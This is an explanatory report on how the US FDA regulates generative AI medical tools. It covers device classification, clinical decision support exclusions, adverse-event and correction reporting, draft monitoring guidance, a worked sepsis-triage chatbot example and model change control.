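# Testing Generative AI in Healthcare After Deployment, and What FDA Says About Monitoring It

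## Generative AI in hospitals, and when it counts as a medical device

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or audio in response to open-ended input. In medicine it usually uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that one company trains and other companies build products on. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar consumer examples, but hospitals more often use generative AI in a product with another name, sold by a vendor that pays a supplier for the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Some of these products are legally medical devices, but many are not, and this determines most of what federal device law requires of a maker once the product is in use.

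FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for the agency's outside advisers on digital health, contrasts generative AI with older medical AI. Older systems mostly classify or measure, for example by outlining a tumour on a scan or estimating a risk of sepsis, and they generally give the same answer for the same scan. A generative model produces new content that resembles its training data, which is so extensive that developers typically cannot know everything in it. In FDA's example, one foundation model could underlie both a tool that finds tumour tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

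The clinical uses of generative AI vary considerably in their stakes. A note-writing tool, often called an AI scribe, turns the conversation in a visit into a draft clinical note. A chart summariser condenses years of records into a page. Other tools draft replies to patients' messages, suggest diagnoses or treatments to a doctor, or chat with patients directly. Radiology vendors also want their tools to draft reports. Aidoc (2026) is developing a product that writes preliminary text for chest X-ray reports, and says its clinical AI as a whole reaches nearly 2,000 hospitals worldwide. Patients also use chatbots on their own. MedTech Dive reported that, at an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who use large language models (foundation models for text) had used one for mental health.

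Two kinds of error matter throughout this report. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that reads as if it were genuine, such as a diagnosis in a visit summary that neither the doctor nor the patient raised. An omission is the absence of important information, such as a penicillin allergy missing from a chart summary that lists the patient's medicines correctly. Omissions are probably harder to catch in ordinary work, because the summary reads fluently and the reader would have to check the whole chart to find the gap.

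### Why a test before release does not settle later performance

A developer can test a scan-reading tool on a few thousand scans and learn roughly how it will do on the next thousand, provided the patients and scanners stay similar. Such testing is less predictive for generative AI. Users can type or say whatever they like, so a tool may receive a combination of symptoms, laboratory values and history that nobody tried during development. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs, so a developer who runs each test case once sees only one of many possible answers.

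*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists the parts of a product that can change over time: the model, the prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives it), the retrieval step that fetches documents for it, and the guardrails that block certain outputs. The manufacturer, the company legally responsible for the device, does not control some of these changes. FDA compares this to using off-the-shelf software, where the manufacturer gives up control of the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety. The manufacturer may also be unable to find out how the supplier trained the model.

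The setting in which a tool is used changes even if its code does not. A hospital might extend the tool from specialists to generalists, or open a clinic whose patients speak other languages. The old test scores would then come from a different population than the one the tool now serves. US device law is poorly suited to such changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use.

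### What makes software a device

The federal definition of a device covers an instrument, machine or similar article whose intended use is to diagnose disease or other conditions, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Software alone can qualify. Intended use means the objective intent of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. FDA can infer that intent from their statements, the product's design and how they distribute it, so a disclaimer on the packaging does not settle what the intended use is.

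Containing a language model therefore does not by itself determine whether a product is a medical device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Foundation models generally have no medical intended use of their own, but a company that builds one into a product for diagnosing disease has made a device, and FDA focuses on that product.

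Generative AI complicates the idea of intended use. FDA gives the example of a phone app that reports known interactions between a herb and a drug, which the agency considers low-risk and generally leaves alone. If the app used a generative model without enough control, it might start directing patients to a different herb and drug, which is treatment advice its maker never meant to offer.

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and reviews them before sale by one of three main routes:

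- **510(k) notification** is for a low- to moderate-risk device that the manufacturer can show to be substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.
- **De Novo classification** is for a low- to moderate-risk device that has no such predicate.
- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt from review before sale. FDA "clears" a device through the first route and "approves" one through the third. "Authorise" covers all three routes.

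FDA's documents differ in legal force, and people confuse them. A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under a statute, and it has the force of law. Final guidance gives FDA's current thinking and is not binding, except where it repeats a requirement already in a statute or regulation. The word "should" in guidance marks a recommendation. Draft guidance is a proposed version that FDA publishes for comment. A discussion paper comes earlier still. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's page on its August 2026 discussion paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation. According to Innolitics, a professional society's roundup still called it draft guidance on the day it came out. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI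 in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that by early November FDA had received hundreds of comments on how to regulate these devices and still planned to develop a policy.

"Enforcement discretion" means that FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a type of software. The software may still legally be a device, and FDA could reverse this policy without approval from Congress.

### Four tools at the boundary

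In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the device definition, among them software for the administrative support of a health care facility and software that serves as an electronic patient record. It also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, interprets that exclusion. To fall outside the definition a function has to meet all four statutory criteria:

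1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, whether about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

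A note-writing tool is probably not a device if it only records what happened in the visit. FDA counts help with clinical documentation among administrative uses, and the Cures Act excludes software for administrative support. If the vendor adds a panel of suggested diagnoses or orders, that panel needs its own analysis under the four criteria, whether or not the note-writing function is a device. A tool that puts an invented diagnosis in a note is harder to classify, because the vendor never intended it to do so. FDA's staff raised this concern in 2024, and the 2026 guidance does not resolve it.

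A chart summariser for clinicians has a good claim to the exclusion if it works from written records and lets them trace each statement to its source. FDA names patient data reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, as functions that can satisfy the third criterion. The exclusion allows software to use a radiologist's written findings, but software that analyses the image itself is a device. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyses it fails the first criterion.

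**A tool that recommends treatment to a doctor** may or may not be a medical device. For example, FDA would not count a tool as a device if it ranks treatments for an irregular heartbeat that the doctor has already diagnosed, and shows the guidelines and patient details behind the ranking. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device, because it gives a specific direction and leaves the doctor too little time to examine its basis. FDA connects this to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

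FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxed its policy on tools that give a single recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA will use enforcement discretion when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. FDA would still oversee that software if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Another example is software that predicts future cardiovascular events, but the policy doesn't cover predictions for the next 24 hours.

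Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The lack of a definition is manageable for a tool with a narrow purpose. But the vendor of a generative tool that answers almost any question would have to know that the tool gives a single answer only when only one is clinically appropriate, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that in advance.

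The fourth criterion may be a greater obstacle. FDA recommends that the vendor describe in plain language how it developed and validated the software and on what data, and that the output flag missing information. In one of FDA's examples, a tool ranks depression treatments from a database of studies for a doctor who has plenty of time to decide. The tool is still a device because the doctor cannot see the full study reports or learn which studies best matched the patient. A language model generates its answer from statistical relationships in its training data. Making it retrieve and cite guidelines helps, but the doctor can check a citation more easily than the reasoning used to apply it to the patient.

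**A chatbot that tells a patient whether to seek emergency care.** This is the clearest case of the four. The exclusion covers only recommendations to health care professionals, and FDA states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the device definition. FDA does not apply its device requirements to some low-risk patient software, such as certain health reminders. Advice about whether chest pain needs an ambulance is much riskier, and the agency's 2026 discussion paper places that sort of advice high on its scale of risk. A patient may get nearly identical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, but MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under FDA's purview.

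Much of the generative AI in hospitals therefore falls outside device regulation, as vendors intended. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies keeping to administrative work and established guidelines until the agency clarifies what it wants. A summariser that omits an allergy can hurt a patient whether or not it is a device, but its device status changes who has a duty to look for the error.

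### What FDA has authorised

FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had about 1,450 entries in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology and most cleared through 510(k). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) dates an update to 4 September, after which the total was 1,614. The research service found no sign that FDA had authorised a generative device, and *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), from The Medical Futurist, found no sign of one in the September list. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive in September that the agency had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device.

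Devices built on foundation models are already on the market. In September 2026 DeepHealth announced clearance for software that uses a foundation model to find and mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Its output, a marked location on an image, is the same kind that older detection software gives. Products that write the report are at an earlier stage. Aidoc's has a breakthrough designation, and so does one from Harrison.ai, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). That status gives a developer closer contact with FDA and priority in review, but it does not permit sale. FDA has also admitted some generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic,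 delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

One clearance seems to contradict the official count. On 25 June 2026, UpDoc announced what it described as the first cleared software device with patient-facing large language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) attributes that description to the company, but Innolitics went further in its headline, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026).

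FDA's records describe UpDoc more modestly, and the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database entry classes it as a drug dose calculator. FDA (2025) cleared it in a letter of 23 December 2025, under the number K253281, to help adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice, and the software computes the next dose from the clinician's plan. The predicate was d-Nav, an earlier dose calculator that takes entries by keypad or from a glucose meter. Neither the company's summary nor FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions artificial intelligence or a language model. The application included no clinical study. FDA also authorised a plan for future changes,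 on condition that the dosing logic stays deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

The two accounts are compatible. UpDoc says that language models talk with the patient, and FDA reviewed a calculator that lets users enter data through conversation. FDA's 2024 background paper used "GenAI-enabled device" for a device in which generative methods are integral to the output or functionality. On a narrow reading, UpDoc does not qualify, because a fixed rule produces the dose. Innolitics similarly describes the cleared product as a conversational interface to a deterministic protocol. FDA's list could also miss such a product, because the agency finds devices mainly through AI-related terms in their public summaries, and UpDoc's summaries contain none. FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive.

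If the company's account of its product is right, UpDoc is fair evidence that a language model can reach patients inside a cleared device. It does little to show that FDA has accepted a generative model's medical judgement. The conversation still matters to safety, because if the software mishears a glucose reading, a fixed rule will compute the wrong dose. FDA's decision summary describes software testing and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but it gives no error rate for readings that patients report by voice or chat.

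## What FDA requires and recommends after a device is released

Once FDA authorises a device, its manufacturer has legal duties for as long as the product is in use. Most of these duties begin when a device hurts a patient, a customer complains, or the company decides to fix something. The general rules do not require a manufacturer to retest its device on any schedule. FDA recommends that kind of monitoring for AI devices in a draft it has not finalised, and it can require monitoring of particular devices.

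### Deaths, injuries and malfunctions

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain harms. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the terms broadly. A device "caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury if it was, or may have been, a factor. Failure, poor design, labelling and user error all count, so nobody has to establish that the device was at fault before reporting. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent harm.

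The deadlines below come from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, legal publisher FindLaw's copy of the rules, and *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. Each deadline runs from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
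| Manufacturer | Death or serious injury | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Malfunction likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Reportable event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 work days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
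| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injury | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction | The manufacturer | 30 calendar days |

Hospitals are "device user facilities" under these rules, along with nursing homes, ambulatory surgical centres and outpatient diagnostic and treatment facilities. User facilities also send FDA an annual summary. They don't have to report a malfunction that has not contributed to a death or serious injury, but can do so voluntarily. A physician's office is not a user facility, even if it belongs to a group practice. A family doctor whose patients use an AI triage tool therefore has no federal duty to report an injury that a hospital would have to report.

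The definition of "become aware" is one of two that fit generative AI awkwardly. A manufacturer becomes aware when any employee acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, so a support agent reading an email describing such an event is enough. Thousands of stored conversations that no employee has opened probably are not enough, although a lawyer could argue otherwise.

FDA defines a "malfunction" as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim in the labelling. This definition is easy to apply to an infusion pump that should deliver 5 millilitres an hour and delivers 50. But the specification of a generative tool may be a rate, such as correct advice in 95% of test conversations, and the tool can give a wrong answer and still meet it.

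A manufacturer that learns of an event must investigate it and evaluate the cause. The eCFR lists what FDA regards as reasonably known to the company: anything in its possession, anything it could get by contacting the hospital, and anything it could find by analysing or testing the device. For a chatbot, this seems to include the stored conversation and the versions of the model and prompt in use at the time. According to FindLaw's *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a hospital must follow up reasonably within its own facility but need not seek out information it does not reasonably know. This leaves most of the investigation to the manufacturer, which suits a hospital that bought the tool from a vendor and cannot see how it works.

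### Complaints, corrections and removals

The rules on complaints are meant to catch some of the many errors that hurt nobody. The Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, replaced most of FDA's own quality rules with ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device manufacturers. The requirements of the old rules and the ISO standard are substantially similar, according to FDA's draft lifecycle guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), discussed below.

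eCFR's *Control of records* requires a manufacturer to keep records of how it reviewed, evaluated and investigated any complaint that a device may have failed to meet a specification. For a complaint that it investigates or must report to FDA, the manufacturer must record the device, the date, the complainant, the nature of the problem, any corrective action and any reply. It can skip the investigation if it has already investigated a similar complaint and records why it didn't investigate again. This exception avoids unnecessary work on a simple defect such as a broken hinge. With a language model, it could hide a worsening problem, because the two-hundredth complaint about an invented diagnosis looks much like the first. The manufacturer would need to count similar complaints to notice the increase.

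ISO 13485 requires companies to collect feedback after production, use it in risk management, and analyse their data for trends. This is the closest the general rules come to a duty to monitor. But the standard covers everything from scalpels to software and specifies no error measure, sample size or testing interval for AI models, so a company that logs complaints and reviews them each quarter may well comply.

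Part 806 of FDA's regulations may apply if the manufacturer decides to fix a device already in use. A "correction" is a repair, modification, adjustment or relabelling of a device where it is used, and a "removal" takes the device away from there. The manufacturer must report either one to FDA within 10 working days of starting it, if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation of the law that may present such a risk. It need not report again if it has already given FDA the information in an adverse event report. If it decides a correction is not reportable, it must keep a record of its reasons.

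The threshold here is lower than for adverse events because "risk to health" includes temporary or reversible harm, so a company may have to report a software fix to FDA even if no patient has been seriously hurt. People often call these actions recalls, which is misleading for software. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory staff, notes that a recall does not necessarily mean users must stop using the product or return it. For an AI tool, it may mean an overnight update. FDA can also order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm.

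### Duties attached to particular devices

FDA has three ways to demand more of a given product, and any of them could include regular testing.

The first is a surveillance order under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA can issue one for a moderate- or high-risk device if its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The other grounds mostly concern implants, life support outside hospitals and use in children. The manufacturer then has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to begin surveillance, which FDA can generally require for up to three years unless the company agrees to longer. A patient-facing triage tool could qualify on the first ground. But if the tool were built on a language model, the supplier might replace that model more than once before surveillance started.

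Second, FDA can set special controls, which are binding requirements for every device of a certain type. It usually writes them when it authorises the first device of that type through the De Novo route, and later devices cleared through 510(k) must meet them too. FDA may not publish the regulation until much later. On 30 November 2026 it codified special controls for software that analyses images from a swallowed camera capsule, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). FDA had first applied the classification in December 2023. The controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

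FDA can write conditions into the approval order for the highest-risk devices, which need premarket approval. These conditions may include continuing evaluation of the device and periodic reports on its safety, effectiveness and reliability. Lower-risk devices can also have conditions. For example, UpDoc's insulin software has conditions on its future changes.

FDA can already require repeated tests of a generative device. Without a surveillance order, a relevant special control or a condition of approval, a manufacturer has only the general duties. Most AI devices have reached the market through 510(k), where these additional requirements are less common.

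### The draft guidance on monitoring

FDA published the draft lifecycle guidance on 7 January 2025 and had not finalised it as of early December 2026. Its fiscal 2026 agenda put the final version on the B-list, which covers documents FDA publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* on 2 October that finalising the guidance is now among the agency's top goals for fiscal 2027, along with drafting separate advice on generative AI. Until then, the January 2025 text only proposes recommendations, and manufacturers cannot know which ones FDA will keep.

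In the draft, FDA writes that manufacturers "should" have a monitoring plan to help them identify and respond to changes in performance after release. A few lines later, it writes that they "must" monitor device performance and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, citing Parts 803 and 806. Those parts are the reporting rules described above. They apply to what a company has already learned and do not require it to run a test set every month, even though the "must" sounds like a duty to test.

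The reason for monitoring is that AI models depend heavily on their training data, so their performance can change when their inputs do. FDA uses the term "data drift" when the systems that supply a device's inputs change over time in ways that may affect performance and that users may not notice. It also mentions changes in patient populations and disease patterns. Users are less likely to notice a decline if the process is highly automated, or if the output is a prediction and a different clinician later sees whether it was right. FDA concludes that testing before release may not fully control the risks. It does not treat all drift as dangerous, and wants the manufacturer to work out whether a given change affects safety or effectiveness.

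According to the draft, a performance monitoring plan may include:

- methods for collecting and analysing data that would identify a change in the model's performance and assess its effect on safety and effectiveness;
- methods for watching the likely causes, such as a change in patient demographics, in how common a disease is, in users' behaviour or in the input data, including corrupted data with missing values or duplicate records;
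- software processes with a mechanism for monitoring the device where it is deployed;
- a plan for issuing updates and corrective actions promptly;
- procedures for telling users the results of monitoring and what the manufacturer has done about them.

This is a reasonable outline for a sepsis score that reads twenty fields from an electronic record, because missing values and duplicate records can break such a score. It is less useful for a chatbot, whose inputs are sentences. FDA's monitoring section does not mention hallucinations, omissions, or what to do when the supplier of a foundation model replaces it. It also leaves the manufacturer to choose the metric, the sample size, the testing interval, and the level of decline that should prompt action.

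The draft recommends that a manufacturer include its monitoring plan in the application if it relies on monitoring to control a risk. Whether a plan is otherwise needed depends on the route to market. For a 510(k), FDA generally does not require one unless a special control for that type of device calls for it, or in certain other circumstances. For a De Novo request, a plan may be necessary to control the risks, and FDA may then make it a special control for later devices of the type. For a premarket approval, FDA may make the plan a condition of approval. Any applicant can include a plan voluntarily, and FDA encourages companies to discuss it with the agency beforehand.

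FDA also says it generally does not assess a company's compliance with the quality system rules when it reviews a 510(k). A company could therefore obtain clearance with a minimal monitoring plan in its internal files, or none, without FDA having checked. An inspection might find the gap later.

Congress requires the maker of a "cyber device", roughly one that runs software and can connect to the internet, to submit a plan for monitoring and addressing security vulnerabilities after release. No equivalent statute covers a decline in a model's clinical accuracy. The draft connects the two subjects at one point. An attacker could degrade a model by gradually shifting its input data, and FDA lists continuous performance monitoring among the possible defences against forged or altered data.

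*Telling users.* FDA's definition of "users" includes clinicians, patients, and administrators who help decide how to deploy a device, so a hospital's AI committee would be a natural recipient of monitoring results. But the draft recommends only that the plan describe a procedure for communicating those results, and doesn't specify how soon or in how much detail. A hospital that wants quarterly error rates would be wise to require them in the contract.

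The draft's most detailed advice on patient subgroups concerns testing before release. If a company reports only overall results, good results in some groups can hide poor results in others. FDA recommends breaking results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment, and where relevant by the user's skill. If the company makes a specific claim about a subgroup, its study needs enough patients to support the claim statistically; otherwise it should include a reasonable number from each subgroup. For the period after release, FDA says in general terms that controlling bias can include representative data for monitoring and evaluation across subgroups. Its list of what a plan may contain mentions demographic change as a possible cause of decline but doesn't include error rates for each group. A plan could therefore follow the list and still miss a triage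 tool getting worse only for patients who write in Spanish.

If monitoring reveals a problem, the fix may need a new submission to FDA. A predetermined change control plan, described in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), can settle in advance whether some fixes need one.

### A missed case of sepsis

Suppose FDA has authorised a chatbot that tells patients whether to seek emergency care. According to its labelling, the tool sends at least 95% of people with warning signs of sepsis to an emergency department. A hospital offers it to patients, and over two weeks five of them describe fever, confusion and fast breathing. The tool advises each of them to book an appointment with their doctor. Four go to hospital anyway and recover. The fifth waits eighteen hours, arrives in septic shock, spends a week in intensive care and loses several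 toes.

The hospital's duty to report starts when one of its medical staff learns of the connection between the tool and the injury, for example when an emergency doctor reads the conversation on the patient's phone. The injury counts as serious because it was life-threatening and left permanent damage. The doctor cannot know whether earlier treatment would have saved the toes, but the hospital must still report because the tool may have been a factor. It has 10 work days to report to the manufacturer. If the patient had died, it would also have had to report to FDA. It has no duty to search for the other four conversations, or to report them if it finds them.

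The manufacturer must report the injury to FDA within 30 calendar days of any employee learning of it, and must also investigate. Its engineers will probably retrieve the conversation and run the same messages again. The device may well give the right answer this time, but that would not show that it worked, because its answers vary from run to run. The engineers would have to repeat the test many times to estimate how often it fails.

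Nobody was seriously injured in the other four conversations, so they are reportable only if they were malfunctions that would be likely to cause a serious injury if they happened again. The company could argue that these misses fall within the 5% miss rate its labelling allows. The counterargument is that a tool for spotting emergencies does not "perform as intended" when it sends a confused, feverish patient to a routine appointment. In its 2016 guidance on device reporting, FDA also says that once a malfunction has contributed to a serious injury, the manufacturer should presume that it is likely to do so again. If the company accepts that the fifth conversation was a malfunction, it is therefore hard to justify not reporting the other four. The regulation does not settle how to treat single errors by a device whose specification is a rate.

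The 5-day deadline could apply too. The period starts when a manager or someone responsible for safety reporting becomes aware, from any information "including any trend analysis", that reportable events call for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Five similar failures in two weeks might persuade a cautious manager that such action is needed. If the company then changes the prompt so that the tool sends such patients to emergency care, that change is a correction to reduce a risk to health, so Part 806 applies unless the company has already given FDA the same information.

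The manufacturer does not have to follow up other patients or run a fixed set of sepsis cases every month unless FDA has issued a surveillance order or attached a special control or condition. The supplier of the foundation model has no reporting duty if it sells a general-purpose model and is not the device's manufacturer. In practice, none of these duties would currently apply if the same advice had come from an ordinary consumer chatbot.

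In a second version of the example, there is no known injury. The tool has about 1,000 conversations a month with people who have warning signs of sepsis. At release, it misses the signs in 2% of these conversations. A year later, after its patient population has changed, it misses them in 4%, so missed cases have risen from 20 to 40 a month. Some of those people will be harmed. But each of them received calm, plausible advice, and many will go to other hospitals, where staff won't ask what the app told them. If no employee of the manufacturer has information that reasonably suggests an injury or a reportable malfunction, no reporting deadline has started.

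Even a manufacturer that measured the rise might have nothing to report, since 4% is still within the labelled claim. At 6%, the tool would fail its specification, and because sepsis is so dangerous, the company would find it hard to deny that a recurrence could cause serious injury. It would then have to report to FDA within 30 days. If the company fixed the problem at 4% to reduce the risk to patients, it might have to report the correction. A company that saw the same figure and left the tool alone would have no correction to report, but its quality system should still require it to evaluate the risk.

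What gets reported under these rules therefore depends on what the manufacturer promised and how hard it looks for problems. A company that makes few claims and measures little will tend to file fewer reports than a careful competitor with an equally good product, so neither FDA nor a hospital can safely read a low count as evidence of safety. The monitoring plan in the draft guidance would fill much of this gap, but most manufacturers can legally do without one for now.

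### How much surveillance there is in practice

Muralidharan and colleagues' *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) examined FDA's public approval documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 9.0% included a prospective study for surveillance after marketing. This is often cited as the share of FDA-registered AI tools that had a plan for surveillance after release, but a prospective study is narrower than a plan. A manufacturer may monitor its product under an internal procedure that never appears in a public summary, so the true share with some kind of plan could be a good deal higher. The figure is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot tell which companies monitor their products than that 91% do not. The sample also predates the draft lifecycle guidance.

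Injury reports are also a poor guide to the safety of AI devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined the reports in MAUDE, FDA's public database of adverse events, for roughly 950 AI devices that reached the market from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports, and the hundreds of others probably had problems that went unreported. The researchers concluded that the existing system is insufficient for judging the safety and effectiveness of AI devices. One of their objections is that FDA designed it to catch faults in individual devices, so it does not readily capture a model that has become less accurate because its patients have changed.

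Recalls give a somewhat better picture, since they record what companies decided to fix. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 950 authorised devices to FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation, but this is an association and may partly reflect which companies and products skip clinical studies. The early timing suggests that some serious faults surface soon after release, when a hospital's checks would be most useful.

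All three studies are about older kinds of AI, mostly software that reads images or signals. When an imaging tool marks the wrong spot, a radiologist can compare the mark with the scan, but an omission from an AI-written summary leaves no mark to check. Reports therefore probably miss a larger share of the errors made by generative tools.

### What FDA asked in September 2025

FDA has said that it wants better evidence about devices in use. It asked for information on 30 September 2025, with replies due by 1 December (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covers AI devices in general, including generative ones. It is for discussion only and proposes no policy change.

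FDA observes that many AI devices are evaluated mostly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which use fixed sets of past cases. These tests can establish a baseline, which a hospital needs to know whether later results are worse. But FDA says they "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments", where clinical practice, patients, data inputs, infrastructure, users' habits and clinical guidelines all change. For example, testing a new version of a model on a fixed set of sepsis cases can show that it has become worse at those cases, but not that patients have started to describe their symptoms differently, because the test cases stay the same.

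The agency put its questions under six headings:

1. **Measures.** Which indicators do organisations use for safety, effectiveness and reliability, how do they define and weight them, and over what period do they measure?
2. **Methods.** Which tools and processes do they use to monitor devices proactively, and how do they balance expert human review against automated checks?
3. **Data.** Do they rely on health records, device logs or patients' own reports, and how do they deal with records that are incomplete or incompatible?
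4. **Triggers.** What prompts a closer evaluation, and how do they define a decline in performance and respond to it?
5. **Users.** How do people's habits change a device's performance over time, and which designs or training keep its use safe?
6. **Practicalities.** What obstacles and incentives have they met, and how do they protect patients' privacy?

FDA said it was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinical settings and supported by real-world evidence. That is sensible, but it favours large health systems and vendors with monitoring teams, and a small rural hospital may have had little to submit.

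In January 2025, FDA recommended that manufacturers plan to detect and respond to declining performance. Nine months later, under the fourth heading, it asked them what counts as a decline. FDA returned to monitoring in August 2026 in its discussion paper on generative devices (FDA, 2026). For now, a manufacturer that follows the draft guidance has to define a decline itself, so a hospital comparing two vendors' reports should check that both use the same definition.

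## When the model changes: updates, change plans and outside suppliers

A hospital that notices its AI summaries leaving out medicines often cannot tell why. The vendor may have rewritten a prompt, the vendor's supplier may have replaced the model, or the hospital's own laboratory system may have renamed a field. Which part changed determines who can find the cause and who has to act on it.

| What changed | Example | Who can see it | Who must act, if the product is a device |
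|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer changes its product | A rewritten prompt, or a model trained on new data | The manufacturer, and the hospital if someone tells it | The manufacturer, which must decide before release whether FDA has to review the change |
| The supplier changes the foundation model | A new version behind the same name | The supplier, and the manufacturer if it gets notice or its tests pick up the change | The manufacturer |
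| The hospital changes its configuration or connected records | A new template for nurses' notes | The hospital; often not the manufacturer | The hospital, under its contract and its own policies; the manufacturer once it learns of a fault |
| Drift | More patients who write in Spanish | Nobody, until someone measures it | The manufacturer, under its general duty to manage risk |

The categories overlap. FDA's term "data drift", for example, would also cover a change in the data caused by the hospital deliberately replacing a laboratory system. A hospital that keeps a dated log of its own changes can save the manufacturer weeks of looking for a fault in the model.

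Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups were lobbying FDA to make developers answerable for safety and performance. The groups argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This is a good argument for prompts and models, but a weaker one for templates and record systems, which developers usually cannot see.

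FDA's quality rules fit deliberate changes best. Under the Quality Management System Regulation, a design change triggers verification after release. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that a generative device may drift, changing continuously without any discrete modification, and suggests that FDA may need to update the regulation.

### When FDA has to review a change

A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) before it makes a major change to a cleared device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The same rule applies to devices that FDA authorised through De Novo. For a device with premarket approval, the manufacturer generally files a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness.

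The manufacturer first decides whether a change needs a new 510(k) and records its reasons, but FDA may later disagree. Because the test is whether a change *could* have a significant effect, a company may have to submit a new version even if it expects that version to be better. Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity or to return a device to its cleared specification usually doesn't need a new 510(k), while one that significantly affects what the device does clinically usually does.

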